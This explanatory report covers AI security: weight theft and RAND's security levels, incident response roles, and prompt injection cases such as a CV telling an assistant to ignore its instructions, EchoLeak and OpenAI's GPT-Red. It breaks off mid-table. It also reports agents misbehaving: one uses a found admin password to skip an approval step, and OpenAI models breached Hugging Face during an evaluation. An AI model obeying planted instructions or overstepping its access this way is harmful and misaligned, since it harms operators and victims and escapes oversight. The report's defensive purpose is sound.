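# Securing AI systems against hacking, and how governments respond to AI incidents

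## What does it mean to secure an AI system, and who is responsible for it?

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with AI systems themselves. Its practitioners try to stop outsiders from stealing, tampering with or steering a system, and to limit the damage when a system does harm without any outsider's help. In its draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide for organisations that use AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes this work from using AI to defend ordinary networks and from defending against attackers who use AI, though the three overlap. An AI system has more parts to protect than the chat window that users see.

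### The parts of an AI system

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, and a recruitment firm pays to use it to screen job applications. The company that trained the model is the developer. The recruitment firm, which runs the model in its own business, is the operator.

Training starts with enormous quantities of data, mostly text. An attacker may want to read private material in it, such as medical records, or to plant material so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants, which is called data poisoning. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the example of fake reviews that lead a model to favour certain products. Attackers may also target the developer's code, which contains training methods that a competitor would like to have. The code relies on outside software libraries, any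 of which can carry a flaw or a planted change into the developer's systems.

Training produces the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, are the developer's most valuable asset.

To sell access to a model, its developer loads the weights onto servers, usually in a cloud provider's data centre. An attacker who controls those servers can read customers' questions, copy the weights or take the service down. An attacker who steals a user's account gets only the conversations stored in it and free use of the model.

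Credentials are the last target, and the easiest to overlook. The recruitment firm connects its assistant to tools so that it can look up applicants in a database and email invitations. That makes the assistant an agent, a model that can act over many steps, and each connection needs a password, key or token. A thief who has these credentials can use the database and email directly, without going through the model. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) reports that, in the experience of the customer response team at Amazon's cloud business, these machine credentials never appear in the inventories responders work from, so when one leaks, nobody can tell what it gave access to or what will break when they cancel it.

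Security specialists sort the possible harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) defines an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers any of these properties of information or an information system, or that breaks the law or security rules. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something. Theft of the weights breaches it, and so does model inversion, in which an attacker queries a model until its answers reveal private records from its training data. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system. An attacker can violate it by planting a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a secret phrase triggers some hidden behaviour. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker can disrupt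 it by, for example, flooding a translation service with requests.

These categories fit AI well, but they miss some kinds of harm. A system can keep all three properties and still do damage through wrong answers or unintended actions. Participants raised this problem at a NIST workshop in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### What AI adds to ordinary computer security

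Unlike most stolen data, which goes out of date, a stolen copy of a model's weights is a working product. It will still run after the developer changes every password, and without the filters and monitoring that the developer kept on its own servers. This is why the research institute RAND has a five-level scale just for how well a developer guards its weights.

A second difference is that a language model receives the operator's instructions and the document it is working on as one run of text. In a well-built database program, the programmer can mark where the command ends and the user's text begins, so the database never treats that text as a command. Without such a boundary, a model may follow instructions hidden in a document, which is called prompt injection. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, describes a CV with a hidden line telling a recruitment firm's AI assistant to ignore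 its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the assistant might obey. Developers try to train models to give real instructions priority, or to label the data as data, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that such methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The agency suggests treating the model as a confusable deputy, an assistant with real authority that a stranger can persuade it to use. If that is right, an operator does better to limit the model's authority than to rely on the model never being fooled.

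Then there is the fact that an agent acts. A faulty spreadsheet does nothing until somebody relies on it, while an agent sends the email or logs in to the next system itself. Unplugging one machine may therefore not stop it, because it can hold access to several services at once, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the same workshop. US agencies now assume that capable agents will look for gaps. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the standards institute, the US signals intelligence agency and the US civilian cyber agency, asks developers to design their controls on the expectation that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. (The document speaks of "super intelligence", or SI, which is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

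### Theft, manipulation and misbehaviour

AI incidents fall into three kinds. In a theft, someone copies the weights or another secret, and the original still works as before. In a manipulation, an attacker alters, controls or steers the system, which is then called compromised. In a misbehaviour, the system acts against its operator's intentions without an attacker causing it.

NIST staff categorize incidents a little differently. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes two categories: AI as the target of an attack, which includes theft and manipulation, and AI as the source of harm, which includes malfunction and misuse by customers, such as getting a model's help with a weapon. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) adds that AI may be only the attacker's tool. Theft and manipulation should be separate categories because they require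 different first responses, as three incidents at the recruitment firm can show.

On the first Monday, the developer discovers that somebody copied the weights to an unknown server over the weekend. The assistant still works normally, and switching it off would inconvenience customers without doing anything about the copy. The developer has to close the route the thief used, find out whether the transfer finished, and save the logs that might help identify the thief.

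A week later, the assistant has approved twelve weak candidates whose CVs all contain the same hidden sentence. The firm should stop the assistant from reading new CVs, cut off its email and keep the files as evidence. The developer does not need to shut the model down for everyone else, since the model's weights are unaffected. If the cause were poisoned training data, every customer would have the same problem and the developer would have to go back to an earlier version.

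On the third Monday, a manager has told the assistant to fill a vacancy by Friday, and it uses an administrator's password it found in a shared folder to skip the approval step. No hidden sentence or intruder caused this. The danger is that other copies of the same model will act similarly under the same kind of pressure. For this case, the federal guidance recommends automatically shutting down the agent's activity, pausing similar agents and revoking the credentials it accessed, according to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

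Organisations responding to a real incident have to work out its cause themselves. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, in July 2026, the company did not know at first which model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted its own models had done it during an evaluation. The incident looked like an intrusion to Hugging Face but was misbehaviour to OpenAI. The federal definition of a control incident depends on the cause: NIST, NSA and CISA count whatever an agent does because of a prompt injection or a backdoor as "instructed", and so exclude it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga complains that this leaves a blind spot for victims. Mitiga sells to such organisations,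 but the complaint has some force, because the distinction helps a developer find out what went wrong but is of little use to a victim who can see only the break-in.

### The stages of incident response

Incident response means detecting a breach, containing it, removing its cause and getting back to normal. Lawyers and security teams commonly divide it into six stages. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, lists them as preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. NIST dropped its diagram of a similar cycle in 2025 because it dated from a time when incidents were rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and organisations can't wait until the end to learn from an incident. In NIST's current model, governing, identifying risks and protecting systems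 are continuous, while detecting, responding and recovering make up the incident response itself.

Preparation matters more with AI because much of the evidence is easily lost. The same prompt can produce a different answer the second time, so investigators cannot reliably reproduce an incident by running it again. They need the original prompts and outputs, the model version and a record of each tool the agent used. Saul points out that this evidence will not exist unless someone collected it beforehand.

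Identification means confirming that an incident has happened and working out which parts of the system it affects. Containment depends on how the operator built the system. CoSAI recommends filtering the input of a simple chat model, wiping the memory of a model that remembers earlier conversations, and disabling the tools of an agent. In each case, it recommends first making copies for the investigators.

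The advice conflicts on whether to shut agents down immediately. The federal guidance favours automatic shutdown, and participants in NIST's workshop warned that agents may act faster than people can respond. But Saul has seen customers improvise and do more damage than the attacker did, because killing an agent halfway through a task corrupted the systems that depended on it. An operator can probably reconcile the two by deciding in advance which agents it can stop at once and who may accept the consequences of stopping the others.

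Eradication removes the cause, whether that is poisoned data, a stolen key or a hidden way back in that an agent left. For recovery, the October guidance says the developer should check, before restarting, that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. It also warns that if the incident happened during training, a careless fix may reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. Older practice has no real parallel to this warning. The guidance makes reporting a separate stage that continues throughout the response.

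### Who does what

Most of the work falls to private companies. CoSAI holds the developer and whoever hosts the model responsible for the soundness of the model and the security of the servers. The customer is responsible for its inputs to the model, its own filters and noticing incidents. A cloud provider, which operates between the two, may spot an attack before its customers do because it can compare activity across many of them. It can also cut off a service within minutes. NIST advises settling in the contract whether the provider may do this without asking, and adds that a provider with that much access is itself a risk.

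The victim of an attack runs its own response. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, reported the matter to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Governments play a supporting role. In the United States, The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a directive from President Obama, sets out the basic division of labour. The FBI leads the "threat response", which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes as investigating the crime. DHS leads the "asset response", meaning technical help for the victim, and now does this through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. A draft national response plan from CISA (2024) keeps these three roles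 and lists the affected organisation's own response as a fourth.

A lead agency's role under the directive is to coordinate. The directive gives no agency new power over private companies, so what each body may do depends on other laws.

| Body | US and UK examples | Main job in an incident | Power over private systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cyber agency | CISA; NCSC | Warnings, guidance, technical help | Mostly advice; enters by invitation |
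| Police | FBI; National Crime Agency | Investigation and evidence | Can compel evidence and enter systems, generally with a warrant or court order |
| Signals intelligence agency | NSA; GCHQ | Finding out who is behind an attack | Can enter systems secretly for intelligence, mainly abroad |
| Military cyber command | Cyber Command; National Cyber Force | Disrupting attackers abroad | Can enter and disrupt foreign systems; no general authority over companies at home |

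CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. With private companies it has little more than persuasion and some narrow subpoena powers, such as one for tracing the owner of a vulnerable system tied to critical infrastructure. Its usefulness therefore depends on its contacts. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts were worried that the White House had left CISA out of a new AI group that would have to work with infrastructure operators. Britain's NCSC is in a similar position, although it belongs to GCHQ, which can hack under warrant. When frontier models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet in the summer of 2026, the NCSC responded with a statement calling for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected, and referring readers to its guidance.

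The police can go much further. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to access hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States and delete the backdoors that hackers had left there, in many cases before the owners knew about it.

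## How could a frontier model be stolen, and what would stop it?

The theft of a model's weights can't be undone the way a server hack can be by deleting a backdoor, and governments have few ways to act against copies that are already running. Most of the effort therefore goes into preventing the theft.

Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online in 2023, and in January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that one of its models had leaked. RAND (2024) cites both leaks and describes at least one as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time.

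RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* supplied most of the field's vocabulary. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report focuses on the weights because they are the product of expensive training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but RAND estimates that someone who already has the weights can produce about 750 words of output for less than half a cent. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning the way its layers fit together, but may be able to work that out from the weights file.

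### Thirty-eight ways to steal the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to a model's weights. Attackers have used the great majority of them against real targets. Many are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and the software's maker had issued a fix more than two years earlier.

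An attacker can also steal a model without hacking, by bribing or blackmailing an employee or getting an accomplice hired. RAND's list of routes includes military takeover and armed break-ins, such as the one in 2007 when masked thieves stormed a Chicago data centre. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, describes how China obtained plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into the less secure companies on the project and working inwards.

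Any one of these can be enough for an attacker to steal the weights, so money spent on closing one does nothing about the others. Encrypting the main copy well does not help if a researcher has left a second copy on a poorly protected server.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed about the routes that few people outside intelligence agencies ever see, such as side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets from a machine's radio emissions, power use or timing. RAND suspects its estimates are too low. Such attackers typically stay inside a network for years before anyone notices, and national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of major state operations.

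### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

A developer has to know which attackers it wants to stop before it can decide how much protection is enough. RAND describes five classes of attacker by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. Each security level would probably stop the matching class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One operation at most | Main measures it adds |
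|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Encrypted weights, login with a second factor, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, testing by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | No direct reading of the weights, few copies, monitoring of staff |
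| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, specialised chips |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Storage with no outside connection, security equivalent to that for top-secret material |

The first two levels are largely good practice that any careful company would follow. At SL3, a developer has to start treating its own staff as possible thieves, which changes how they work on the model. A researcher at SL2 may copy the weights to another server to use them, but at SL3 even authorised people can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Such software is hard to write, because even a harmless-looking function that returns one weight at a time can be run often enough to copy the whole model. RAND suggests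 limits of 100 people who can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 who can work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies.

RAND also asks developers at SL3 to assume that the attacker has some unexpected access. They therefore need two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

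At SL4 the developer no longer trusts ordinary software and hardware to enforce the important rules. The experts put most hope in confidential computing, and overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in 2024. With this technology, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of the processor, using a key that never leaves that part, and runs only audited code. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations of the top class, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

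### The 2026 standard for SL5

RAND offered its levels as a rough guide for security teams, and many of the tools for SL5 had yet to be invented. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made the first attempt at detailed specifications in March 2026, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical side consists of about 100 people from AI companies, government and the data centre industry. The draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer among its contributors, though neither necessarily endorses everything in it.

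The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that US government contractors already have to use. Many of the controls leave blanks for each organisation to complete, and an overlay fills these in and adds guidance. For example, one control tells an organisation to install access control vestibules, small spaces between two interlocking doors, at locations of its own choosing. The SL5 overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the areas where people handle protected information. A company that already follows the catalogue can quickly see what SL5 would add.

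The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, as updated in June 2026, has 43 controls in ten families, including access control, personnel security and supply chain risk management. These controls are only part of what SL5 would require. This first version covers things that take years to arrange, mostly involving buildings, chips and staff. For example, it is hard to add radio shielding to the walls of a finished data centre, or a security feature to a chip whose design is complete. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch within six months of deciding to.

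The design begins with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The weights sit in isolated areas of this network called weight enclaves, each inside a single building. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Researchers run their experiments elsewhere on the internal network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

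AI chips are a weak point for now. The draft calls for them to protect a model's weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and chip makers' published security claims don't cover physical attacks.

The draft's measures are meant for a company whose models are close to carrying out AI research by themselves, and would suit a chatbot business poorly. The draft argues that such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and could operate without an internet connection. Most of these measures would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out of the company's systems, although none is aimed specifically at that.

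### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

The limit on outgoing data is the one defence that works even when nobody has noticed the intruder. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief can copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second stretches that to about 11.6 days, which gives a security team a fair chance of noticing.

A thief does not need the whole file of a model's weights. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but models still work decently with every weight rounded to 4 bits, which shrinks a one-terabyte file to 250 gigabytes. Many large models also consist of separate parts called experts, only some of which are active for any given word, and RAND warns that as little as a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the rounded version is 62.5 gigabytes.

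For SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves the protected area each year to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or 1.6 kilobytes a second.

| What the thief copies | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabyte a second | At 5 per cent of a terabyte a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights (1 terabyte) | 13 minutes | 11.6 days | 20 years |
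| Rounded to 4 bits (250 gigabytes) | 3 minutes | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the rounded version (62.5 gigabytes) | 50 seconds | 17 hours | 15 months |

Only the bottom row of the last column looks unsafe, because the smallest version could be stolen in fifteen months. An intelligence agency could easily wait that long, and a slow leak is much harder to spot than a fast one. This one would run at 2 kilobytes a second, far too little to stand out in the traffic of a busy data centre. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. The limit then falls to 5 gigabytes a year, and the smallest version takes twelve and a half years to steal, by which time it would be obsolete.

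But serving customers also requires sending data out. If 10,000 people each receive 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, at roughly four bytes a token, the service sends out 4 megabytes a second, about 2,500 times the 5 per cent limit. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

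They may have been picturing different uses. A strict limit is plausible for a model that only a company's own researchers use, especially if, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest, the company processes results inside the enclave and sends out only the conclusions. Such a limit looks unworkable for a large public service. It also depends on frontier models staying large. RAND concedes that limiting the flow of data may stop being a workable defence if much smaller models become dangerous.

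### Where the developers stand

Developers do not announce which security level they have reached, so the public relies on guesses from people who know the companies. In February 2024, Ladish put most of the leading companies between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. It added that a few advanced ones might have begun on SL4 and that some were still much lower. Both speakers were arguing for more spending on security, and neither had measured anything, but their guesses are consistent and suggest slow progress.

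The companies' written promises were weaker still. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy proposal by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, reviewed the safety policies that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by 2025. For models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned SL2, which should stop opportunists but not crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

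Google's plan promised only a minimum. The company has a reputation as one of the best-defended in the industry, and its real security was probably better than the plan. But Thiergart's own example of how things go wrong came from Google, where an engineer left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

No frontier developer can have reached SL5 as the task force describes it, because suitable chips were not on the market when the task force published the draft in March 2026. A state that made stealing a particular model its top priority would therefore probably succeed, if RAND's classes of attacker are roughly right.

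### Stealing the ideas instead

The engineer at Google took documents, and a rival may want to know how to build a model more than it wants the model itself. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report that extends the 2024 one, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They call the novel techniques and know-how behind such gains "algorithmic insights".

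Limits on outgoing data can't protect an insight that fits in a few sentences. Participants in the workshop that RAND held for the report said the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A thief who steals a model's weights has a working product the same day. Stealing a training method is less immediately useful, because the thief needs computing power, data and good engineers to get anything from it, but can then apply it to every later model. The report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model they trained much more usable.

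Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels for the same five classes of attacker. They list 44 attack vectors, most of them taken from the weights report. The new ones include former employees, people who look over a researcher's shoulder, and spies who get researchers to reveal more than they intended in conversation. Experts rated several vectors, such as exposed passwords and former employees who talk, as feasible even for amateurs.

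The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At the second level, staff informally limit sensitive work to the teams that need it. The third level adds formal controls: labelled documents, lists of who may enter each compartment, and software that watches for unusual behaviour by staff. At the fourth, researchers face strict rules on foreign travel, must report relationships, and may work remotely only from approved locations. The fifth forbids remote work on the protected insights, provides living quarters on site, and lets nobody belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. The authors admit this last rule suits AI research badly, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

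They take no position on which ideas a company should keep secret. They suggest that a developer could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation needs no theft of files at all. The copier sends a model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and uses the pairs as training examples for a model of its own. The new model learns to imitate the old one and picks up some of its abilities. It has different weights, and it may be smaller and less capable, but the copier avoids much of the expense of working out how to produce good answers. Microsoft researchers did this openly in 2023 with Orca, a small model that they trained on GPT-4's written explanations. (RAND lists model extraction separately. There the attacker tries to reconstruct the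 weights themselves from the model's responses.)

No barrier around the weights prevents this, because the developer sells the answers. A million answers of 4,000 characters each take up only 4 gigabytes, or 0.4 per cent of the size of a one-terabyte model, which is well within even the strict limits above.

So the defence has to look at the pattern of questions. At SL3, RAND advises developers to watch for abnormal numbers of queries, both per user and across all users, since a copier may spread the work over many false accounts. The developer can then refuse to answer or suspend the accounts. RAND regards such defences as less reliable than ordinary security measures. A business that sends thousands of similar questions every hour for legitimate reasons may look much like a copier.

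Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence of how much a developer can gain from better methods. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, despite training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They attribute this partly to distillation from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The case shows that distillation can save money and computing power, but it does not establish that DeepSeek copied an American model, since a company can also distil its own. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported can also make the saving look larger than it was, because it covered only the final training run. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

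Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that SL5 should protect, because someone could distil a copy of the model from them. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, which would also give a copier less to learn from. Keeping the best model for internal use would almost completely prevent this kind of copying, but the developer would lose the income from customers.

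### Whether SL5 is possible, and who would pay

RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest security levels. At the extremes, some believed that SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Past breaches support the pessimists. Ladish recalls that Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including intimate details people disclose to get a security clearance. RAND's list of victims includes several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. Cutting a network off from the internet helps, but states have been breaking into such networks for well over a decade.

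However, a thief who gets in still has to copy out a very large file, and a slow enough connection limits even the most skilled hacker as much as any other. This seems to me the best reason to think SL5 could protect model weights.

An insider could steal a model by carrying it out of the building on a drive, which is why vetting staff matters so much. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a determined state. If the links cannot, companies will have trouble training one model across several data centres, because the sites would have to exchange results on physical drives.

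The measures that slowed researchers the most were also the most controversial. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unrealistic. Safety researchers depend on tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings as much as other researchers do. Much of the popular software for this needs full access to the weights, so using it would break the rules from SL3 upwards.

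Thiergart said in 2025 that the compartments typical of government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She added that official clearances take too long, many of the key technical staff are not US citizens, and hardly any engineers want to move to the desert to live beside a data centre. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments their central principle. The two sides disagree partly because they want to protect different things. Researchers can still talk freely when the weights are behind a restricted interface, but not when the ideas themselves must be kept secret. A company could therefore protect its weights at the highest level long before it could do the same for its ideas.

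SL5 would also be expensive. Ladish guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he stressed that the figure was rough. He thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but no further. Nevo expects companies to spend too little because they bear only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages their models, and because a company that pays for strong security when its rivals don't will fall behind them.

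Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national programme coordinated by the White House. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would first build small pilot sites that run models without training them. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these centres and run them with companies, much as it does its national laboratories. US intelligence agencies and military hackers would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them.

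Like the task force, Nevo wants to create the option of SL5 without obliging anyone to use it. This makes the plan easier to accept because it need not slow anyone down today. But a company that can reach SL5 within six months still has to decide to do so, perhaps while its competitors decide otherwise. Its model could be stolen before it gets there, since a thief with a fast connection needs only minutes to copy it.

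The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals, except at sites that handle classified material. In July, NIST released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines the threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations, and invited comments until 25 September. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that the final text could gain some force through government contracts, which is how earlier NIST publications became binding on contractors.

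### Models with published weights

These defences don't apply to a model whose developer has published the weights. Anyone can download them, so RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies. The developer has to judge before publication whether the model is risky enough to justify controlling who has it.

People can remove safety training from a published model as easily as from a stolen one. Ladish's research group spent a few hundred dollars removing it from Llama 2, which Meta had published. Anyone running a published model still has to make sure that their copy is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.

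## How can an attacker turn an AI system against its owner?

If a company's AI assistant can open its emails or customer records, an attacker can try to make the assistant disclose them. The attacker may not need a copy of the AI model to do this. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in something the assistant reads. An attacker can also poison the data a model learns from, or compromise the software, models and passwords the system depends on.

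### An email assistant reads a hostile message

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to check her inbox for anything urgent. One new message looks like an advertisement, but its sender has added an instruction telling AI assistants to mark the email about tomorrow's contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the summary looks normal and she misses the deadline.

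*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that used a scenario much like this. The 464 participants usually had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 per cent of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack, which a real attacker usually can't do.

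An attacker who wants to steal information also needs a way to get it out. In 2025 the security company Aim Labs found one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a firm's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that an attacker could email an employee and wait for Copilot to read the message while answering another question. Copilot would then gather confidential data and put it in a web request, which one of Microsoft's own services would pass on to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click on anything, and the email got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it, and knew of no customer who had been attacked. A related flaw in ChatGPT's research agent was harder to notice because the data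 left from OpenAI's servers and might never show up in the victim's own monitoring.

Eighteen months later another security team, Cato AI Labs, found three more ways to do the same thing to Copilot, as TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports. Copilot refused a direct command in an email but followed it when the researchers presented it as a routine business requirement. Microsoft has fixed these flaws too, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had exploited them. But criminals have started trying similar attacks. The security company Barracuda found real phishing emails written to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

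### Why the fix for databases does not work here

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. On a badly written website, an attacker could type a database command into a search box and the database would run it. Programmers stopped this by enforcing a boundary between commands and text, which language models lack. David C, the technical director who wrote the NCSC's article on prompt injection, notes that SQL injection is now rare, although it took a decade of breaches before most websites adopted the fix.

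A language model predicts the next word fragment from all the text it is given, including the advertisement and any label that marks it as data. David C therefore expects that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose owner can't accept the remaining risk.

### Training the model to resist

Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions. The developer's rules come first and the user's request second, while a web page or an email has no authority. Developers usually train this by showing the model many attacks and rewarding it for ignoring them. But the model can learn to recognise those attacks and still fail to resist new ones.

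OpenAI's solution was to train an attacker as well. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to write prompt injections by practising against other models. In each round, the attacker may change one thing the defending model will read, such as an email or a search result, and it can test drafts before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes its original job. As the defender learns to resist one trick, the attacker has to find another. OpenAI used several defenders because an attacker that faced only one tended to settle on a single kind of attack. The project used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, which made it the largest safety training run any company had documented.

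GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, and GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts in the same scenarios. On harder attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50 and 89 per cent of attacks. Training clearly helps a great deal, but a company would not accept a security measure that failed this often.

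### When the attacker adapts

A defence that stops every attack on a fixed list can still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They designed attacks for each defence and revised them after every failure. These adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. One defence marked the trusted text, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Adaptive attacks beat both more than 95 per cent of the time, although a fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time.

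The number of tries matters too. Anthropic measured this for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites the figures. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for the next model, Opus 4.6. The newest figures come from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) assigned 16 cooperating AI agents to each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and could test up to 320 messages between them.

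| Model and task | Tries | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
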